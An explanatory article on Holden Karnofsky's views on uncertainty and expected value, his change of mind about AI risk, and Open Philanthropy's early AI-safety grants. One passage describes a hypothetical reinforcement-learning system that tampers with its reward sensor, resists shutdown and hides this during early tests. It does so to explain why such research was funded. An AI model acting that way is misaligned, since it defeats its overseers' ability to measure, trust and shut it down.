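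Asteroids were a less speculative case. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in 100 million years, so the chance in any century is one in a million. Astronomers had spent about $100 million ruling out an imminent impact. Kaas calculated that each $10,000 had saved one expected life and one ten-billionth of humanity's future. This beats aid if the whole future matters at least ten times as much as everyone alive today.

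These figures are less decisive for AI than Kaas suggested. It is not absurd to give a 1 in 10,000 chance to an estimate of eight lives per dollar that rests on a chain of guesses. An estimate can also be 10,000 times too high without being worthless, and Karnofsky thought the institute's work might do harm. The prior has to be extreme only if the donor also counts the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Kaas counted them, as do many people who work on existential risk.

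He found no good reason for a prior that extreme. A donor's own experience is weak evidence about the best attempts to influence the whole world, just as seeing a million white swans in the northern hemisphere is weak evidence about swans in the southern. He also cited a reductio by Carl Shulman. If humanity builds a lasting civilisation, asteroid tracking was immensely cost-effective. A prior that rules out immensely cost-effective charities would therefore imply that humanity is doomed, and it would be strange to conclude that from the distribution of charities.

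Kaas then tried a prior with a fatter tail, in which one charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars and one in a million saves at least 100,000. A donor who narrowed the field to 100 charities, one of which belonged to the second group, would expect to save 1,000 lives per million dollars by picking among them. Narrowing the field that far takes evidence strong enough to multiply the odds that a charity belongs to that group by about 10,000. Becoming 90% sure that an aid charity belongs to the first group takes evidence nearly as strong, multiplying the odds by about 9,000. Donors often become that confident about aid charities, but they can use trials and death rates. Work on AI risk had no comparable evidence, which was Karnofsky's original complaint.

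### What the argument excludes

Karnofsky replied that he thought Bayesian adjustment defeated the case for a charity that relied on the size of the stakes and had no strong argument that it could make a difference. He had never thought it defeated the case for existential-risk charities in general. He thought he and Kaas agreed that such a charity needed a good overall case, and that they probably disagreed about whether MIRI had one.

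He also repeated that his prior was about actions, not outcomes, and added that it was about how good each action is relative to the alternatives. Suppose one action has a 1 in 10¹⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives and another has a 50% chance of saving one. By these figures, the first saves 10²⁰ lives in expectation. But a donor may have overestimated the first action's chances or overlooked the second's indirect benefits. Nick Beckstead developed this point in the comments, arguing that if humanity has a long future, helping people now may influence it too, so work aimed directly at extinction may not be astronomically better.

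Kaas had considered one indirect benefit of saving lives, which is that it speeds up economic growth and brings forward the settlement of space. He estimated that a $1 million project would match this benefit if the project had about a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of preventing extinction. Faster growth is therefore a poor reason to prefer aid, but his estimate does not cover every effect Beckstead had in mind, such as making society better at handling dangerous technology.

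Karnofsky added that someone can give a claim a very low probability and still be open to evidence for it. If someone is about to announce a random number between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰, most of the possible numbers have almost no chance of coming up, but anyone would believe the announcement. This is true, and Kaas had made a similar point about recognising a friend in a foreign country. But an announcement is excellent evidence, because the speaker would hardly ever name that number if another had come up. A speculative estimate of a charity's impact is much weaker evidence, because people can produce one for a bad charity almost as easily as for a good one.

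In the 2014 essay, Karnofsky said it was a misreading of his earlier posts to think that Bayesian adjustment was enough to rule out charities trying to prevent human extinction. He wrote that his views on uncertainty could not by themselves determine where anyone should give, and that a donor who had learned enough about the people and issues involved could be justified in supporting a charity with a very small estimated chance of success. He also believed in taking precautions against the worst threats one can think of, even without precise estimates. MIRI asked him to add that it considered the risk it worked on a high-probability one.

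In the essay's model, investigation makes an estimate less uncertain, which gives it more weight. This helps a charity only if the estimate stays high as the donor learns more. The essay doesn't specify how much a donor has to learn, and meeting researchers doesn't produce a measurable error the way a trial does. Two careful donors could therefore accept the whole argument and still disagree about funding AI research.

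### Later funding disputes

Christian Smith, who had managed GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses, criticised formal corrections for the optimizer's curse in 2019 in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*. The curse is the tendency for the best-looking of many uncertain options to be worse than it looks, because overestimated options are more likely to look best. If 100 causes are equally good but estimates of their value are typically off by a factor of ten in either direction, the top estimate will usually be about 300 times too high.

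Smith discussed the 2011 post, but not the 2014 essay, as a proposed remedy. He agreed that Bayesian adjustment works when there is plenty of data comparing past estimates with results, but most philanthropy has no such data. He found it odd that Karnofsky preferred intuition to an explicit calculation, since anyone who can describe a prior can do the calculation. He thought Karnofsky was recommending ordinary critical thinking and calling it Bayesian.

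This is a fair reason to trust the formula less, but it weakens the case for speculative causes as much as the case against them. Smith imagined estimating his chance of seeing someone emulate a whole human brain on a computer, first thinking of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settling on 1 in 1,000. An expected value based on that figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Smith recommended considering several models and consulting experts who think differently, which is close to the cluster thinking Karnofsky had defended in 2014.

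GiveWell faced the same problem with its health programmes. Noah Haber, who won a prize in its contest for criticism, suggested modelling the full range of possible values for each programme and ranking the programmes by a low point in that range, such as the 20th percentile. Salisbury, a GiveWell researcher, answered that this would correct twice for the same doubts. For example, GiveWell's sceptical adjustments already cut the main trial result for deworming by 87%, though GiveWell couldn't check whether that was the right amount because nobody knows the true effect. Salisbury mentions neither of Karnofsky's pieces in his account of the problem and its remedy.

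The choice of method would matter even more for AI risk. If a project has a 30% chance of being worthless, the 20th percentile of its estimated value is zero, however valuable it might otherwise be. Ranking projects by their 20th percentile would exclude most speculative research. GiveWell's method would not, because it still ranks programmes by a best guess.

One participant on the Effective Altruism Forum observed that people sometimes cite the 2011 post as a reason not to rely on expected values at all. He thought they were misreading it, because Karnofsky only asks donors to give less weight to less reliable estimates.

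Other writers have argued that AI risk is too likely for Pascal's mugging to apply. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against or try to prevent one-in-a-million risks. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* says that people working on AI safety put the chance of human extinction within a decade at 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes higher. Neither argument relies on Karnofsky's 2011 post or his 2014 essay.

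These figures are a reply to people who dismiss AI risk as a one-in-a-sextillion possibility. But a donor also needs to know how much a grant would reduce the risk, and Karnofsky's adjustment applies to the value of the grant. Even if the chance of extinction is 20%, a particular research project may barely change it, or may increase it, as he feared in 2012.

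## What changed Karnofsky's mind about AI risk

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had gone from sceptic to advocate of funding work on AI risk. He gave a fuller account in a personal document published with the post, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. He had also become more positive about effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can, and about speculative, long-term projects in general.

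### What the silence of experts meant

When Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007, he accepted that powerful AI could transform society and might not share human values. But he felt unqualified to judge the Singularity Institute's ideas, so he relied on what other people thought of them. Few people with relevant expertise endorsed the institute, and many people he spoke to found its views silly. He took this as a sign that strong counterarguments existed, though he didn't know what they were.

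Karnofsky assumed that the more important a topic was, the more likely some community of experts had studied it. He reasoned that if those experts ignored the institute, they had probably found good objections that they hadn't bothered to explain. In 2011 he began to think that the difference between tool and agent AI was the objection they hadn't explained. None of the institute's supporters could convince him that future AI would consist of agents, and his friends in technical fields often found the tool idea intuitive. His best-known technical argument against the institute was therefore partly a guess about what experts would say.

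He began to doubt this guess after moving to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked on AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's topics, or afraid of looking unserious for discussing them. They didn't seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing the risk.

GiveWell started a brief investigation in January 2014 and talked to a few AI researchers. Alexander Berger, a colleague of Karnofsky's, described its progress that June in GiveWell's *Potential global catastrophic risk focus areas* (2014). Berger was inclined to defer to most AI researchers, who seemed unconcerned about the rapid development of powerful autonomous agents. But he had not seen a rigorous public assessment supporting their view, and thought one might be worth funding whatever it concluded.

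Karnofsky added a note saying he found the cause considerably more promising than Berger did. He guessed people were neglecting the problem without a good reason, and hoped to make it a priority if he was right. He published the note in the same month as *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, so he no longer dismissed AI risk when that essay came out.

The note also said that the stakes justified work on AI "even at a relatively low probability of having impact". Karnofsky meant a higher probability than the tiny ones in the similar-sounding reasoning he had spent three years criticising. The post suggested that AI and the two other leading candidates might each have a 1% or greater chance of causing extreme harm within 50 to 100 years.

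### A failed prediction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of highly capable AI, later in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it before its release and thought it made much the same case as the institute, only more clearly. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it.

Instead, the book attracted a lot of positive attention. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", which is how to give AI systems goals that match human values. Karnofsky didn't find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use an argument like his tool-agent distinction. Friends in the field gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

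That last observation weakened his old view the most, because people can't have good reasons for rejecting arguments they have never considered. Karnofsky gave no numbers, but a simple calculation shows how much a failed prediction like this can matter. Suppose he had been 80% sure that experts had strong unstated objections, and thought a famous book would have a 90% chance of drawing them out. If the book drew out none, his confidence should have fallen to about 29%, assuming he would have recognised a strong objection when he saw one.

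GiveWell's investigators had paused their work when they learned that the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation, was planning a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Two people attended the January 2015 conference on Karnofsky's behalf, including Jacob Steinhardt, who had done the calculations for the 2014 startup example.

After the conference, a wide variety of experts supported research on AI's risks as well as its benefits in an open letter. Elon Musk then committed $10 million to such research. In March, Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update". Karnofsky acknowledged that the letter was too broad to count as an endorsement of *Superintelligence*, but the letter and reports from the conference together convinced him that he had been wrong about the hidden counterarguments.

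People who attend a conference on AI risk are probably more worried about it than their colleagues. Open Philanthropy made a better check in early 2016, when it asked 35 AI researchers it didn't know well to talk, making a particular effort to reach sceptics. It had held 25 conversations by May. Staff met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, and most of the researchers had not spent much time on the question. A few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk, so the conversations may have missed the people most likely to have strong objections.

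Karnofsky concluded that no academic field was responsible for studying AI risk. It involved both technical and social questions, and it had little to do with the immediate problems computer scientists worked on. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom or the staff of MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute). He had once doubted the cause mainly because experts showed little interest in it. He now took their lack of interest as a sign that the cause was neglected, which made it more attractive to a donor.

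### Why tools looked less likely

Progress in AI also weakened his argument about tools. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. For example, the AI company DeepMind built a program that learned to play Atari games by choosing moves that raised its score. Karnofsky thought this approach might make it much easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool.

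Karnofsky's proposed tool would also have to explain its recommendation to a human user. Deep learning made this harder because it trains large artificial neural networks, and people find it extremely hard to work out how a trained network reaches its answers. Karnofsky had known in 2012 that agents might be easier to build and that AI might be hard to understand, but he thought both unlikely. By 2016 he saw a greater risk that the tool approach would fail, though he had not given up on it entirely.

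This evidence was about how developers were building AI, which he and Yudkowsky had disagreed about in 2012. It did not depend on how many experts endorsed the cause.

### The case for making AI risk a priority

By early 2015 Karnofsky believed the risk was real, but he wasn't sure the cause still needed Open Philanthropy's money, because the events that had persuaded him might have persuaded other donors too. The Future of Life Institute, which was about to distribute roughly $6 million of Musk's donation, received nearly 300 applications. Open Philanthropy helped review them, with advice from Dario Amodei, and found more good proposals than the institute could afford to fund.

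It therefore contributed $1,186,000 in August 2015, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*. The competition funded 37 projects in all. Open Philanthropy thought the biggest risk was that the research would not be useful, a risk it thought the whole field faced at that stage.

Over the same year, Karnofsky came to think that transformative AI might arrive sooner than he had expected. He used this term for AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

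Karnofsky made the full case on 6 May 2016 in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He called the cause an outstanding opportunity because it was important, neglected and reasonably tractable. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more "with moderate robustness", and at 1% or more "with high robustness". Rating the robustness of each figure is in the spirit of the 2014 essay.

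Karnofsky argued that the stakes outweighed the 90% chance that the work would not be relevant within 20 years. He wrote that Open Philanthropy was "operating in an expected-value framework" and was interested in unlikely outcomes with a large potential impact. But his 10% estimate covered only the chance that the technology would arrive in that time. He thought a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, because he expected people to take precautions, and he gave no probability that a grant would prevent one.

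Karnofsky's greatest reservation had long been whether anyone could do useful work so early, because he expected AI to change too much for existing research to remain relevant. The shorter timeline weakened this objection, and conversations about specific technical problems weakened it further.

One such problem was that a reinforcement learning system might increase its reward by tampering with the sensor that measures it, then try to avoid being shut down. It might do this only once it was sophisticated enough to discover the strategy, so it could look safe in earlier tests. Karnofsky thought researchers could start looking for ways to prevent this. Even if their solutions failed, the work would help more people understand the risks.

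He still thought it would be easy to do harm. Publicity might encourage exaggerated news coverage and premature regulation, which could turn AI researchers against the whole subject. He also worried that his closest technical advisers and the effective altruism movement were reinforcing his views in an "echo chamber".

### The first large grants

Open Philanthropy's early grants on AI risk included these:

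| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1,186,000 |
| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | $5,555,550 over five years |
| September 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 for one year |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 over three years |

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced its grant on 29 August. Russell led the new centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy hoped it would help establish AI safety as an academic field. Staff predicted a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation. This prediction let them check their judgment long before anyone could know whether the research had reduced the risk.

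MIRI (2016) announced a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy on 6 September, the same day Karnofsky published his change of mind. It was the largest grant MIRI had ever received. Open Philanthropy had arranged reviews of five of MIRI's best papers or results, and still had "strong reservations" about its research.

The larger grant in 2017 came after an outstanding machine learning researcher gave a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research, based on the balance of advice it had received. But it thought the review made a much more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. The review was a main reason for multiplying MIRI's annual funding by two and a half, although one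 favourable review is modest evidence.

OpenAI, then a non-profit research company, received far more than the others. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board and a role in overseeing its safety work. Open Philanthropy said it was willing to spend a lot "for a relatively small chance of very large impact", and that explaining its full reasoning would be too difficult.

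It also disclosed that Amodei and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy consulted other AI labs and safety organisations before making the grant. People this closely connected are still likely to share some errors, so by the logic of Colin Rust's correction to the 2014 formula, their agreement should count for less than agreement between strangers.

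### Karnofsky's work since

Open Philanthropy later made more than 240 grants on AI risk. Karnofsky increasingly focused on causes meant to affect the distant future, and Berger joined him as co-CEO, as Karnofsky announced in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*.

On 29 April 2024, Karnofsky left Open Phil to become a visiting scholar at a think tank, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Berger (2024), in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, wrote that Karnofsky would study which AI capabilities might raise the risk of a global catastrophe and how to detect them early. In January 2025, Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time.

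At Anthropic, Karnofsky worked on the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as its voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks from AI. He led the development of the third version, released in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when it would be dangerous. Karnofsky thought such specific commitments had been a mistake and flexible goals would reduce risk more effectively. He did not think the AI systems of early 2026 posed a high risk of catastrophe, but he doubted that voluntary policies could keep the risk low.

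### Whether his method changed

Much of the 2016 account suggests that Karnofsky kept his method and applied it to new evidence. He still thought it unwise to bet on ideas "just because they seem logical and have no obvious flaws". He said he had always been willing to pursue strange ideas, but only after a thorough investigation. He also thought people with little time to investigate could reasonably support GiveWell's top charities.

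Karnofsky did not retract his earlier writing on uncertainty. He said he had written the two 2011 posts and the 2014 post on cluster thinking partly with the people who introduced him to AI risk in mind. He had thought they accepted extraordinary claims without extraordinary evidence. After getting to know more of them, he found that key staff at MIRI and at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute rarely relied on tiny probabilities and generally argued that the scenarios they worried about had at least a 1% or 10% chance. If so, he had misjudged these people, but his objection to Pascal's mugging could still be correct.

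The formula in the 2014 essay shows how the same method could lead him to the opposite conclusion. Suppose a donor estimates a grant's value at 100 based on the argument for AI risk, with an error of 50, and at 0 based on expert opinion, with an error of 10. The combined estimate is about 3.8. If the donor then learns that the experts have barely considered the question, he has reason to trust their opinion less. Raising its error to 100 increases the combined estimate to 80, although the argument for AI risk is no stronger.

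The same example shows why someone might say that Karnofsky relaxed his method. The answer depends heavily on how much the donor trusts conventional opinion, and he came to trust it less on other subjects too. He became less likely to treat a lack of expert support as evidence against an argument. He also required less evidence to conclude that people had ignored an unusual idea without good objections to it. Expert opinion and track records had helped decide his 2014 comparison of two charities, so giving them less weight makes it easier for a speculative cause to win.

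He similarly changed his mind about feedback loops, in which people try something, see what happens and adjust. He had once thought they were necessary for doing much good. By 2016 he saw a reasonable hope of succeeding without them, largely because of what he had read about history.

Karnofsky was impressed by successful philanthropists and by research institutions such as Bell Labs, which had aimed for long-term results with little competition or accountability. He also admired the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who had used fairly simple reasoning to reach moral conclusions that his contemporaries found repugnant and later generations accepted. He now thought that a simple, logical argument with an uncomfortable conclusion deserved serious attention until someone found a flaw in it.

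This historical evidence is weaker than his evidence about AI researchers. People remember the thinkers who turned out to be right, and lists of philanthropic successes leave out the failures. Karnofsky tried to allow for this by looking up famous scientists' views on subjects outside their fields, and found fewer bad mistakes than he expected. But he did much of this reading in his spare time and didn't keep good records, so it's hard to know how representative his examples were.

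Karnofsky also considered how far he had been mistaken, in the sense that he could easily have changed his mind sooner or had held his views out of stubbornness, faulty logic or a wish to avoid low-status people. It didn't feel that way to him. He had discussed the arguments at length with their defenders, and he thought new observations had changed his mind gradually. He accepted that other people had learned more with similar effort and had rationally disagreed with him. He thought his changing social circle had played only a minor part, although he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had strong connections to effective altruism.

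He may have been too generous to himself about the timing of his change of mind. His old view depended on what AI researchers thought, and by June 2014, five months after GiveWell began asking them, he already guessed that this view was wrong. He could have made the same enquiries before publishing his criticism in 2012. He did admit that his reasons for changing his mind were "far from conclusive", and that his new views might be at least as flawed as the old ones.
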